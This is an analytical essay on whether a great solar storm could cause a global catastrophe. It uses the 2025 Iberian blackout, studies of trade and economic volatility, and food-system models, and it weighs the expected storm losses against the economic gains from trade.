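High-voltage lines that carry little power tend to raise the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors hold it down by absorbing reactive power. On the morning of 28 April, power began to oscillate across the grid. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure that stopped the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low, and had to switch them back on by hand. At 12:32, only about 58%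 of the reactor capacity was in use.

Other safeguards were weak too. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they did not respond when the voltage rose. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal, so the voltage could rise only a little further before protective devices disconnected generators. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

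| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada loses 355 megawatts (MW) of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz loses 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Five provinces lose another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The three losses of generation totalled 2,010 MW. According to slides by the Electric Power Research Institute, EPRI (2025), the grid had enough reserve to cover a sudden loss of about 2,000 MW. The early losses were therefore about as large as the grid could normally survive, but spare generation does not correct excessive voltage. The last automatic defence, which disconnects customers when supply falls short, did not correct it either. Disconnecting customers lowers the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

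Portugal lost all its power even though the fault began in Spain and no Portuguese generator had disconnected by 12:33:18. According to EPRI, Portugal was importing 2.3 GW from Spain just beforehand, nearly 40% of the 5.9 GW of load that Digital Substation says it lost. It is unclear whether Portugal could have avoided the blackout by disconnecting from Spain, since it would have had to replace those imports within seconds.

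France was much less exposed. It was importing only 1.0 GW from Spain, and the lines between the two countries disconnected about two seconds after their grids fell out of step. A small area of France near the border lost power briefly, and the rest of Europe was undisturbed.

The connection to France was working again within minutes. Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, used it to energise a substation at Hernani, near the border, at 12:43. Hydroelectric plants and the links to France and Morocco helped restore supply, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators.

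Operators also used black starts, which restart parts of a grid without outside power. By 15:30 Spain had eight such "islands" running, according to Power Peak Digest, although some of the first attempts had failed. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00. Nobody has shown how much longer the recovery would have taken without foreign help. Portugal, whose only land neighbour was also blacked out, recovered first, but it had a much smaller grid to rebuild.

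Cross-border lines have not always contained a failure as well as they did at the French border. Power Technology reports that a fault on a line between Switzerland and Italy in 2003 blacked out Italy for about 12 hours. In 2006 an overload in Germany disrupted power supplies in several parts of Europe and as far away as Morocco.

### Whether trade makes incomes steadier

Studies of single disasters are good at detecting losses that spread, because researchers can trace them from a known starting point, but less good at detecting losses that trade prevented. To detect prevented losses, economists look at how much a country's income fluctuates over decades.

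Trade has two opposing effects on economic fluctuations. It encourages a country to specialise, which makes a slump in its main industry more damaging, but it also lets the country buy from and sell to others when its own economy is in trouble. Caselli, Koren and colleagues (2019), in *Diversification through Trade*, estimated both effects with a model based on data for 25 economies and 24 industries from 1972 to 2007. They ran the model twice with the same productivity shocks, once with the actual fall in trade costs and once with those costs held at their 1972 level.

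The fall in trade costs lowered the variance of income by 36% on average, which made the typical swing in income (the standard deviation) about 20% smaller. Being able to buy and sell elsewhere lowered the variance by 41%, while specialisation raised it by only 5%. Specialisation made income less steady in only 13 of the 25 economies, because some countries had moved into steadier industries, or ones whose ups and downs offset those of the rest of the economy.

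The benefit varied widely between countries. Variance fell by 81% in Spain, 78% in Denmark and 73% in Canada, but by only 3% in Japan and 2% in the United States, and it rose by 1% in China. The average reduction also depends on how much countries differ in what they produce efficiently, and is 23% or 53% under two extreme assumptions about that difference.

These results and the evidence from Japan can both be right. Suppose that each of two regions suffers a disaster once a decade on average, independently of the other, and loses 10% of its income each time. If they share every loss equally, each loses 5% about twice a decade. The average loss is the same, but the variance is half as large. A researcher who studied only the disasters next door would still find, correctly, that the link had spread the damage. However, sharing alone cannot explain why the links in Japan more than doubled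 the total loss. The damage must also have grown as it spread, as it does when a factory stops because it lacks one part.

How much sharing helps depends on whether the disasters coincide. If both regions have equally variable incomes and share their losses equally, trade multiplies the variance by

(1 + r) / 2

where r is the correlation between their shocks. The variance halves if r is 0, falls by a quarter if r is 0.5, and does not fall at all if r is 1, because both regions then suffer at the same time. Caselli and colleagues likewise find that openness helps only if trading partners' shocks are not too large or too closely correlated. In their results for France and Italy, the diversification effect actually raised the variance.

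The model probably overstates how much trade helps in a sudden emergency. It assumes that producers can switch to the cheapest supplier in the same year as a shock, but a blackout can stop a factory long before a replacement shipment arrives. The model also omits the possibility that trade concentrates production in a few very large firms, so that problems at one of them can disrupt a whole economy.

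Statistical studies that compare countries disagree about whether more open economies are more volatile. Caselli and colleagues list several that found they are, including di Giovanni and Levchenko (2009), and about as many that found they are less volatile. Such comparisons are difficult because open economies differ from closed ones in many other ways. In one of the more relevant studies for natural disasters, Burgess and Donaldson found that incomes in India's regions became less sensitive to rainfall as railways made trade cheaper.

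### What bringing production home would do

In its *Supply Chain Resilience Review* (2025), the OECD estimates that "relocalising" supply chains, or moving production back within national borders to guard against foreign disruptions, could cut world trade by more than 18% and world GDP by more than 5%. GDP would also become less stable in more than half of the economies studied.

The estimate comes from METRO, a model of the world economy in which prices change and buyers respond. The researchers apply similar disruptions to an interconnected world and to a localised one, and compare the level and stability of output. Localised countries are less exposed to disruptions abroad, but they find it harder to use imports to make up for disruptions at home. In most countries the second effect is larger.

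An earlier paper from the same programme, OECD's *Shocks in a highly interlinked global economy* (2024), used METRO to simulate production shocks in many industries and regions. In most cases a disruption abroad hardly changed output at home, but several shocks together could seriously affect particular industries. Manufacturing was much more exposed than services or food, and countries with strong supply links to large foreign economies were much more exposed than other countries.

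METRO's results are almost the reverse of those from fixed input-output tables, in which about half of the loss from a great storm could fall abroad. Much of the difference probably arises because METRO lets buyers switch suppliers and the fixed tables do not. The evidence from Japan suggests that buyers' ability to switch depends on how much time they have, so METRO should be more reliable for a disruption that lasts a year than for one that lasts a week. The OECD acknowledges that its simulations rest on simplifying assumptions, and notes that a few central hubs in supply networks may magnify shocks.

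The OECD designed its simulations to reflect the supply disruptions of the COVID-19 pandemic, which struck most countries within months of each other. This makes them a better guide to a solar storm than a study of local disasters would be, although the pandemic left power grids intact. The simulations also test a very broad policy. Moving most production home could make a country poorer and less stable, but keeping a domestic stock of something as hard to replace as a large transformer could still be the right choice.

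### What carries over to a solar storm

The earthquake and the Iberian blackout were regional, and most of the firms and power stations that could help were outside the stricken area. Help becomes harder to find as the area grows. If the producers of a share s of some product lose a fraction f of their output, the others must increase theirs by

sf / (1 − s)

Industrial output in the four Japanese prefectures fell by just over 40% at first. If they had made 4.6% of some product, producers elsewhere would have needed to make only about 2% more of it to replace the loss. If a solar storm cut output by the same 40% in regions that made half of the world's supply, producers elsewhere would have to make 40% more.

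A great solar storm would also weaken the protection that trade normally gives, because more countries would suffer shocks at the same time. In the model, Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom are among the countries whose incomes trade has steadied most. They are relatively far north, as are many of their main trading partners. During such a storm, trade with southern Europe, Latin America or South-East Asia would be more useful to them than those regions' usual share of their trade suggests.

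The Iberian grid failed when its voltage rose too high, whereas a solar storm saturates transformers, which pulls the voltage down. Disconnecting customers might therefore work better in a solar storm than it did in Spain, if it happened quickly enough. The speed of the Iberian failure is more relevant to a solar storm than the way the grid failed. Only 24 seconds passed between the loss of generation in Granada and the separation from France and Morocco, and Québec's collapse in 1989 was also very quick. Operators cannot negotiate with their neighbours in that time, so whether a failure stops at the border depends mainly on automatic equipment.

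Restarting the grid would be harder if France were dealing with the same storm. Morocco is farther from the auroral zone and more likely to have power to spare. Spain was sending Morocco 0.8 GW before the blackout, and the same flow in reverse would equal only about 3% of the load that Spain lost. That could help restart power stations but could not supply the country.

The disruptions also differ in how long they lasted. Spain and Portugal restored their grids within 16 hours, which is possible only if most large transformers still work. In Japan, road, rail and port activity was largely back to normal by the end of March 2011, but electricity shortages lasted well into the summer. If a solar storm destroyed many transformers, the shortage could last even longer. Most buyers would gradually find other suppliers in that time, but buyers of large transformers might not, because the wait for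 a new one is already long.

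## Whether a storm could cause a lasting global catastrophe

A region that waited years for new transformers would suffer badly, but that alone would not be a global catastrophe. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a catastrophic loss of life and well-being on a global scale, and suggests the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough guide to its size. In a population of about 8.2 billion, that is more than 800 million deaths. No solar storm is known to have killed anyone, so the case for such a disaster rests on argument and models.

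### The fragile world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that humanity might one day invent a technology that destroys civilisation by default. Manheim thinks collapse may not require such an invention. Under Manheim's 2020 fragile world hypothesis, individually harmless technologies accumulate until society depends on so many of them that it cannot survive a large shock. If technological development continues indefinitely, the chance of a shock big enough to cause complete collapse approaches certainty.

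The hypothesis assumes that new technology will keep making at least one essential system, such as farming, communication or transport, more efficient but less resilient. In Manheim's farming example, a corn farm may rely on remote servers to decide where to water, and a dairy farm may keep its stock records in online software. If the servers fail, the dairy farmer may not know how much feed is left or what to order, whereas a few decades ago the records were on paper. Returning to older methods is hard once the equipment is gone and the people who knew how to use it have retired. Manheim accepts that the assumption would be false if new technology favoured robustness in every critical system. Distributed computing, which spreads work across many machines so that a few can fail, arguably already improves both efficiency and robustness.

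Manheim also assumes that people will not spend their growing wealth on robustness. A company can lose no more than its own existence, so it has little reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits others. Suppose a backup costs $3 million and would, on average, save the company $2 million and everyone else $5 million. The company will not buy it, although society would gain a net $4 million. The assumption about spending would fail if resources became so abundant that spare capacity cost almost nothing, and if competition did not use up the surplus.

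Finally, fragility has to remain hard to detect. If engineers could predict failures, they could add a specific backup for each one, which costs less than making everything more robust. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, carmakers that had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains discovered that their various suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory, which the tsunami had shut down.

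Even if all three assumptions hold, the result could be frequent small breakdowns rather than a collapse. According to Manheim, a collapse also requires that society have no simpler system to fall back on, that failures either spread or share a cause, and that they be rare enough for systems to grow too complex for people to repair. Moderately good protection could therefore be dangerous, because it prevents the small failures that would have revealed a larger weakness.

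Great solar storms are certainly rare enough, since almost all of today's electrical systems date from after the last storm of roughly Carrington strength, in 1921. The evidence on the other assumptions is mixed. Planters that steer by GPS and no longer have mechanical markers have gained efficiency but lost resilience. But Hydro-Québec changed its equipment after the 1989 blackout, and Britain's system operator has bought more spare transformers because of solar storms, so people do sometimes notice a weakness and pay to reduce it. Engineers have also known for decades that large transformers are vulnerable, so the main weakness is not hidden, although some of its consequences may be.

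The hypothesis is about the very long run and gives no date. A constant 0.1% chance of collapse each year would add up to 63% over a thousand years, even if fragility never increased. If that chance halved every century, the total would never exceed about 18%. The long-run risk therefore depends on whether protection improves faster than dependence grows, and Manheim offers examples but no measurements. Manheim thinks the risk in farming is "likely not yet critical".

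### Why a connected world might collapse as one

A solar storm comes from outside society, but Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that most of what turns a hazard into a catastrophe develops inside it. They use "amplification" to mean the process by which harm grows beyond the direct damage. For a solar storm, dependence on a few transformer factories is a vulnerability, and a blackout that leads to food shortages abroad is an example of amplification.

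They think vulnerability is rising because the world is more interconnected, less diverse, and more reliant on technology that no single person fully understands. The food system shows all three, because a few countries and companies supply much of the world with a few staple grains, grown with machinery and manufactured fertiliser.

Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate the effect of interconnection with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each ladder much less likely to fall, but if one falls they all do. The bank models produce the same pattern. Arnscheidt and colleagues accept that all three trends have brought large benefits, including protection from small disruptions. They say their framework is not a complete causal model, so it cannot show how likely a collapse is.

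The framework also includes latent risk, which does no harm until something else goes wrong. After a collapse, for example, survivors might be unable to rebuild industry because earlier generations had burned the most accessible fossil fuels, though they could salvage metal from abandoned cities. A solar storm would have to cause a collapse before this risk mattered. If industry then never recovered, the harm would extend beyond the immediate deaths.

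Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, argues from history that the next collapse would be worse than earlier ones. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) defines societal collapse as the rapid and lasting breakdown of a society's government, economy and other systems of power together, along with a fall in population. He calls societies that rest on domination "Goliaths", after the biblical giant.

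Past collapses were uneven. A woman born in Roman Britain in 360 could have seen its towns, coinage and army disappear by the time she was 60, while an aristocrat in southern France noticed little change except that different people collected the taxes. Many people could return to farming, and some were better off without their rulers. Kemp says in a Guardian interview, *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, that people became taller and healthier after the fall of Rome. He argues that there is now only "one single, interconnected global Goliath", so a collapse would be a disaster everywhere. Penguin, which publishes his book, says he predicts that a collapse would probably be "global, swift and irreversible".

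The best precedent is the end of the Bronze Age. From about 1200 BCE, a network of states around the eastern Mediterranean, including Egypt and Mycenaean Greece, collapsed in less than a century. Kemp reports that states have lasted 326 years on average, while empires of more than a million square kilometres have lasted only 155. Size has evidently not made states safer, but the difference does not show that trade links caused them to fall.

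Kemp's argument is mainly about how bad a global collapse would be, and much less about whether losing power in a few regions could start one. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted nearly every country within months, but no general collapse followed. These works are also not three independent lines of evidence, because Kemp co-wrote Arnscheidt's paper, which cites Manheim for the claim that society may be unable to return to simpler technology.

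### The storm hour by hour

A more concrete account is *When digital systems fail* (2026), which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, wrote with UNDRR and the Paris university Sciences Po. It follows an imagined storm of about Carrington strength from the first warning until months afterwards.

| Time | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 18 hours before impact | Forecasters see a large CME heading for the Earth. Three northern utilities reduce the load on their transformers and airlines begin to ground polar flights, but most organisations do nothing. |
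| 2 hours after | Satellite navigation becomes unreliable worldwide. Air traffic slows, ambulances lose their routing, and banks reject payments because they cannot tell which came first. |
| 4 to 8 hours | Blackouts move with the storm and use up the capacity for repairs. Several grids lose central control, and data centres begin to run out of backup power. |
| 12 to 72 hours | Manual procedures fail. Hospital staff cannot find patient records, and bank branches have no cash to hand out. |
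| After 72 hours | Recovery takes months because only a few factories make the transformers that the grids need. |

A panel of experts, not a model, produced the scenario. ITU describes the scenario's data and timelines as "illustrative" and says they are not probabilistic predictions. The scenario was meant to expose dependencies that organisations overlook, and it does this well. For example, a hospital that has never practised working without electronic records probably cannot start doing so during a blackout.

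Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. ITU says that spillover effects cause up to 89% of "digital disruptions" from natural hazards, but Mühlhofer and colleagues got that figure by simulating the effects of floods and cyclones on basic services in general. ITU also treats the 2012 eruption as a near miss by a storm of Carrington strength, but the newest calculation contradicts this. It is also doubtful that payments would fail within two hours, because good local clocks could bridge the short gaps in satellite signals that Hapgood and colleagues expect.

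The scenario's most important assumption, introduced between the eighth hour and the third day, is that recovery depends on replacing transformers. Before then, most of the blackouts could be voltage collapses, which operators can reverse within hours or days. The scenario does not estimate how many transformers the storm would destroy or how many spares the affected countries have.

### From a long blackout to mass deaths

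If power did stay off for months, water would be the most urgent problem. Treatment works and pumps need electricity, and people survive only a few days without drinking. Utilities can run pumps on generators and lorries can bring in water, but both need fuel.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that above-ground tanks worldwide hold petrol and diesel equivalent to 319 million tonnes of oil. The diesel alone, 147 million tonnes, would cover the oil needs of the world's farms for about 16 months if nobody else used any. A power cut would make this fuel hard to distribute and replace, because filling stations need electricity to pump fuel out of their tanks and refineries need it to make more.

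Deaths would begin early among people who need ventilators, dialysis or refrigerated drugs such as insulin. Hospitals could move some of these patients to places with power if those places were near enough and not overwhelmed. If the factories that make ordinary medicines had also stopped, shortages would later endanger many more people.

Puerto Rico gives a rough idea of how many people a long blackout might kill when outside help arrives. Hurricane Maria wrecked the island's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. The government's official estimate is 2,975 deaths, about 0.09% of the population. At that rate, about 130,000 of the 145 million people who lose power in the severe version of the *Helios* scenario would die. The comparison is crude, because the hurricane also destroyed homes and roads, while the island could get supplies from an undamaged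 mainland. Without outside help, the toll could be many times higher.

Even so, a blackout in one country could not directly kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. If all 145 million people in that scenario died, the toll would be less than 2% of the world's population. Even across Europe, the United States and Canada, which together have about 1.1 billion people, nearly three-quarters of the population would have to die to reach 800 million. A global catastrophe would therefore require either a blackout across most of the world or a food shortage that killed people far from the blackout.

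### Harvests without industry

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated what would happen to harvests if the whole world lost its electricity and most of its industry. They studied wheat, corn, rice and soybeans, which together provide 57% of the calories people eat. Using maps of farmland divided into small cells, they fitted an equation of the form

ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where the x terms describe each cell's nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil, and the b terms measure their effects. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the yield, separate losses multiply. Two losses that would each cut yields by 30% leave 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the original harvest.

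They then changed the inputs to match the disaster. In the first year, farmers still have fuel for their machines, but only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides, and no irrigation that depends on powered pumps. From the second year they have no fuel, manufactured fertiliser or pesticides, and rely on draft animals and manure.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
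|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Yields fall most in the regions with the most industrial farming. They fall by almost 48% in North America in the later years, and by up to 75% in parts of central Europe. In Africa, where many farmers use few manufactured inputs, the average fall is about 26%.

These figures come from comparing places that farm differently today, not from observing modern farms that lost their supplies. The model predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which is hard to believe. It also leaves out several problems that would probably make the losses larger. For example, most corn grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy each year, and few farmers in rich countries know how to work with animals. An earlier estimate put the fall at 60%.

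The effect on people's diets could be smaller than the fall in yields, because much of the corn and soybean crop now feeds animals and people could eat it instead. Moersdorf and colleagues assume people would switch to a mostly vegan diet. They also assume farmers could still obtain supplies and some food distribution would continue, which is optimistic for a world without industry. Global food reserves typically last only four to seven months. If such a loss were global, deaths on the scale of a global catastrophe would be plausible, although the study did not estimate them.

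### What would happen to the food trade

Countries that import much of their food would also depend on what exporters could still sell. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, applied the later-year losses to the trade of 2022. In their model, a country whose yields fall by 30% cuts all its exports by 30%, and nobody finds a new supplier. The share of its imports that a country loses is therefore

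s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …

where s is the share that comes from each exporter and d is the fall in that exporter's yields. A country that buys 60% of its wheat from an exporter whose yields fall by 48%, and 40% from one whose yields fall by 26%, loses 39% of its wheat imports.

Most countries would lose between a quarter and a half of their food imports. The losses would be fairly even, because nearly every country uses some manufactured inputs, and most groups of close trading partners would stay together. A nuclear war that reduced median wheat yields by a similar amount would be more disruptive, because cold would hit northern exporters hardest. Most countries would then lose between half and all of their food imports.

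Jehn and colleagues regard their result as a minimum because it leaves out export bans and the loss of transport. Export bans could matter more than the fall in yields. For example, a country might grow 100 tonnes of grain, eat 60 and export 40. If its harvest fell by 40%, in the model it would export 24 tonnes and keep 36. A government that fed its own people first would keep all 60 tonnes, so its customers would lose all of those imports instead of 40%. Shipping would also suffer if fuel production stopped, although Jehn and colleagues mention fitting ships with sails as a possible remedy.

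Both food studies start from a global loss of industry and do not estimate how likely a storm is to cause such a disaster. They list a storm as one of several possible causes, along with high-altitude nuclear explosions, cyberattacks and extreme pandemics. Moersdorf and colleagues say that geomagnetic storms tend to affect particular regions unless they are extremely strong.

### Why sceptics expect a regional disaster

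Florian Jehn, a co-author of both food studies, concluded in 2025 that there does not seem to be a realistic way for a solar storm to cause a global blackout. A storm can last for days, so the Earth's rotation could expose every longitude to it, but the strongest effects would be concentrated in certain bands of latitude. Jehn expects transformer damage in some regions, which would be expensive to repair and could lead to many deaths if governments managed it badly. The food studies are compatible with this conclusion because they model the effects of a global loss of industry without predicting that a storm will cause one.

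If the damage is regional, the food models overstate the loss. In the models, yields fall by almost half only when nobody can make fertiliser or diesel. Farmers in a blacked-out part of North America could still use supplies from Brazil, the Middle East or an undamaged part of their own continent, as long as ports and roads worked. Even if yields there fell by 48%, a country that bought half its imported wheat from the region would lose 24% of its wheat imports, and other exporters could replace some of the loss.

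Regions that kept their power would also have working industry, which protects strongly against a food shortage. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines the opposite disaster, in which all crops fail but industry survives. It finds that large food reserves would give the United States more time to scale up alternative foods, and that the country might be able to keep most of its industry running even without trade. A world in which most regions had both crops and industry would be far better off.

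Regional damage could still have serious effects elsewhere. Moersdorf and colleagues point out that the United States and central Europe are both highly vulnerable to a loss of industry and important in the food trade, so a disaster in either could set off a wider crisis. Fearful governments could spread that crisis further by banning exports while the world still had enough food.

### Where the two sides part

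Both sides accept that another Carrington-scale storm will come, that it could black out large regions, and that a year without electricity would be deadly. They disagree about whether such a storm could black out parts of several continents at once for months. To do that, it would have to destroy more large transformers than the available spares could replace, in so many places that few regions were left to help.

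Transformer failures in South Africa and the long waits for replacements are reasonably good evidence that damage could last for months. But an early voltage collapse could spare many transformers, and most customers would get their power back before all the repairs were finished. A blackout lasting months in one region is therefore possible but not the most likely result.

The evidence for a near-global blackout is much weaker. The best evidence is from 1859, when disruptive electric fields probably reached telegraph networks on every inhabited continent. But a field that can disturb a telegraph may be too weak to destroy a transformer, and the most intense bursts of current seem to be only a few hundred kilometres across. The latest American estimate, of about 5 million people without power, could be much too low, but the true number would have to be more than 100 times higher to approach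 a tenth of humanity.

The sceptics therefore have the stronger case. A solar storm could cause one of the worst disasters in the history of an industrial country, but it is very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity by itself. The probability is the product of three others:

P(catastrophe) = P(storm) × P(long, near-global blackout, given the storm) × P(a tenth of humanity dies, given the blackout)

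Estimates of the storm's frequency, from 0.2% to 1.3% a year, imply an 18% to 73% chance of at least one in a century. Nobody has measured the other two terms. If they were 1% and 10%, the chance of a catastrophe in a century would be 0.02% to 0.07%. If they were 10% and 50%, it would be 0.9% to 3.7%. These values are illustrations, but they show that better counts of past storms would reduce the uncertainty only slightly, because most of it is about how grids and governments would respond.

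Nobody can rule out a storm much stronger than the one in 1859, and such a storm would make a near-global blackout more likely. A storm during a major war or a severe pandemic would be more dangerous because unaffected regions might be unable or unwilling to help. Jehn and colleagues list a great storm during a pandemic among the combinations that researchers have not yet explored.

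## Whether the gains from interdependence outweigh the added risk

If a solar storm is very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity, most of its expected cost is economic and can be compared with economists' estimates of the gains from trade. Those gains come every year, while a great storm may not come for centuries, so the comparison has to use the storm's average yearly cost.

### The expected loss beside the gains from trade

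The expected yearly cost of a disaster is its total cost multiplied by its chance of happening in a year. The largest loss that Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues calculated was $3.4 trillion, or 5.6% of a year's world output. A chance of 2% to 12% per decade is equivalent to 0.20% to 1.27% a year, which gives

$3.4 trillion × 0.20% ≈ $7 billion a year

$3.4 trillion × 1.27% ≈ $43 billion a year

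That is between 0.01% and 0.07% of world output. The estimate is pessimistic because it assumes every Carrington-scale storm would leave a major industrial region short of power for a year.

Economists measure the gains from trade by asking how much poorer a country would be if it bought nothing from abroad. In the simplest models,

income with trade / income without trade = λ^(−1/e)

where λ is the share of spending that goes on home-made products and e is the trade elasticity, which measures how sharply trade falls when it becomes more costly. Suppose a country spends 92% of its money on its own products. If e is 4, trade makes it 2.1% richer, and if e is 1, 8.7% richer. The gain is smaller when e is large because people who readily give up imports must have close substitutes at home.

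Using models of this family, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2014) put the American gain from trade at about 2% in the simplest version and about 8% once they allowed for many industries and for trade in parts and materials. *Dynamic Models, New Gains from Trade?* (Boehm, Levchenko and colleagues, 2024) gives higher estimates for the United States: 10.5% with the simple formula and newer evidence on how trade responds to tariffs, and 28.3% when the number of exporting firms can change over time. Part of the long-run response to a tariff comes from firms entering or leaving export markets, and a formula that ignores this overstates how easily buyers could do without imports.

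The choice of model also affects the estimated trade elasticity. Simonovska and Waugh, in *Trade Models, Trade Elasticities, and the Gains from Trade*, fit five models that share the same basic formula to the same data on price differences between countries. Each model produces a different elasticity, and so a different estimate of the loss from doing without trade.

The table compares the four American estimates, applied to the whole world, with the higher expected storm loss, which is based on a 12% chance per decade.

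| Gain over having no trade | Share of present income that depends on trade | Multiple of the expected storm loss | Loss per storm that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 28 | 1.5 years of world output |
| 8% | 7.4% | 104 | 5.8 years |
| 10.5% | 9.5% | 133 | 7.5 years |
| 28.3% | 22.1% | 310 | 17 years |

American figures probably understate the world's gain, because the United States depends less on imports than most countries do. Boehm and colleagues find gains above 100% for several economies.

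Even at the lowest estimate of the gains from trade, a storm would have to destroy a year and a half of world output to cancel them, about 27 times the $3.4 trillion loss. Storms that each caused a $3.4 trillion loss would have to strike about once every three years to do the same. The worst case in the current Lloyd's scenario, a loss of $9.1 trillion, does not change the result because it is only about 7% of a year's world output.

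### What trade adds to the loss, and what a retreat would give up

Both sides of that comparison are too large. A world without trade would still have power grids, and a storm would still damage them. Nor is anyone proposing to end all trade. A policy that reduces interdependence is worthwhile only if

p × ΔL > ΔG

where p is the yearly chance of a storm, ΔL is the part of the loss that the policy would prevent, and ΔG is the yearly gain from trade that it would give up.

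Nobody has measured ΔL for a solar storm. In the earlier two-country example, trade accounted for between none and half of the loss, and could reduce the loss if there was spare capacity abroad. If trade accounts for half of the $3.4 trillion and the policy removes all of that, the expected saving is about 0.036% of world output a year, given a 12% chance of a storm per decade.

One estimate of the gain from more trade (ΔG) comes from *Benefit–Cost Analysis of Increased Trade*, which simulates cutting tariffs and effective distance by 10% and making trade agreements 10% deeper. World trade rises by about 5%, bringing $700 billion in benefits and $100 billion in costs in the first year, a net gain of about 0.7% of world output. If giving up that 5% of trade caused an equal net loss, the loss would be 20 times the storm damage it prevented.

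The estimated benefit looks too high. World trade is worth roughly a quarter of world output, so the estimate implies a benefit of well over half the value of the extra trade, yet countries usually need their last few transactions least. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, though, the lost gain would still be about twice the saving.

In the OECD's simulation of a much broader retreat, in which countries bring supply chains home, world output falls by more than 5%. That loss is about 140 times the most storm damage such a policy could plausibly prevent. Closing an economy may also cost more than the standard formula implies. Boehm and colleagues point out that exporters' investments in foreign markets become useless, while the country has too few domestic firms to replace imports and must build more. They estimate that the adjustment takes around seven to ten years.

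Interdependence carries risks other than solar storms, so the storm calculation alone cannot justify every supply chain. *The Law and Economics of Resilience* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that supply disruptions lowered world output by about 1% in 2021. A year like that once a decade would cost an average of 0.1% of world output a year, more than the highest expected loss from solar storms. Together, the two losses are less than a tenth of the lowest estimate of the gains from trade.

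These averages also hide large differences between products. Importing clothes adds almost no risk in a blackout, because people can wait for new clothes, but relying on a few factories for large transformers adds a lot. Under the inequality above, protection can therefore be justified for one product even though a general retreat from trade clearly is not.

### Whether averages can settle it when ruin is possible

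An average is a poor guide for someone who cannot recover from the worst outcome. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base a general objection to cost-benefit analysis on this point in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They define ruin as a loss from which a system can never recover, such as the extinction of a species, and write that someone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin "will eventually go bust with probability 1". The fragile world hypothesis relies on the same reasoning about repeated risk.

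They treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it lasts for ever. Any chance of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They also argue that interdependence makes ruin more likely, because connected losses can reinforce each other instead of averaging out.

Taleb and colleagues limit the argument themselves by accepting ordinary cost-benefit analysis when harm is localised, bounded and recoverable. They place nuclear energy closer to that category because its possible harm is comparatively limited and better understood. A Carrington-scale storm seems to belong there too, since the likely damage is regional and people can replace transformers. Even the death of a tenth of humanity would not be ruin in their sense, because they insist that complete destruction is far more than ten times as bad as the destruction of a tenth.

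Nobody can prove that either trade or a retreat from it carries no risk of ending civilisation for good. A much stronger solar storm, or one during a major war, might still do so in an interdependent world, but poorer and more isolated countries might be less able to survive a pandemic or a failed harvest. If any chance of infinite harm rules out a policy, it rules out both openness and isolation. Choosing between them then requires comparing the probabilities, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

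A large finite value for human life gives more useful results. Suppose that a catastrophe kills 800 million people and that each death counts as a loss of $1 million, for a total of $800 trillion. With the previous section's illustrative chances of 0.02% to 3.7% a century, the expected loss would be between about $1.6 billion and $300 billion a year.

The upper figure is several times the economic loss calculated above, so most of the expected harm from solar storms could lie in an outcome that the economic models leave out. Even so, the upper figure is less than a fifth of the lowest estimate of the gains from trade (about $1.7 trillion a year in a world economy of $84 trillion). A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would need a yearly chance of about 0.2% to match those gains. That is also the better-supported estimate for the yearly chance of a Carrington-scale storm, so almost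 every such storm would have to kill that many people.

That conclusion depends on the value of a life. At $10 million per death, which is closer to the figures US government agencies use, one storm in ten would be enough. But the calculation attributes every death to interdependence, although many people would die in a long blackout in a closed economy too. The risk of catastrophe is a good reason to spend far more on protection than the economic models suggest, but a much weaker reason to give up trade.

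### Why firms keep too few spares

Even if interdependence is worth having, firms may arrange it in a way that leaves everyone too exposed. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *Economic Report of the President* (2022) credits global production with lower prices in the United States and higher incomes in many poor countries, but adds that firms have made supply chains more fragile by cutting stocks and other spare capacity.

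Manheim's point about companies and backups applies to a utility deciding whether to buy a spare transformer. Suppose the spare costs $10 million, and interest, storage and testing come to $700,000 a year. There is a 1% chance of a great storm each year and a 10% chance that such a storm would make this spare necessary. It would then restore power to 100,000 people 30 days sooner. At about $300 per person per day, a typical figure in the American models, that would save $900 million. The expected benefit is therefore $900,000 a year, which exceeds the annual cost, so the spare is worth buying.

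In an outage, the utility loses only its electricity sales, worth roughly $4 per person per day, so its own expected benefit from the spare is about $12,000 a year. It will not buy the spare unless a regulator requires it to or lets it pass the cost on to customers.

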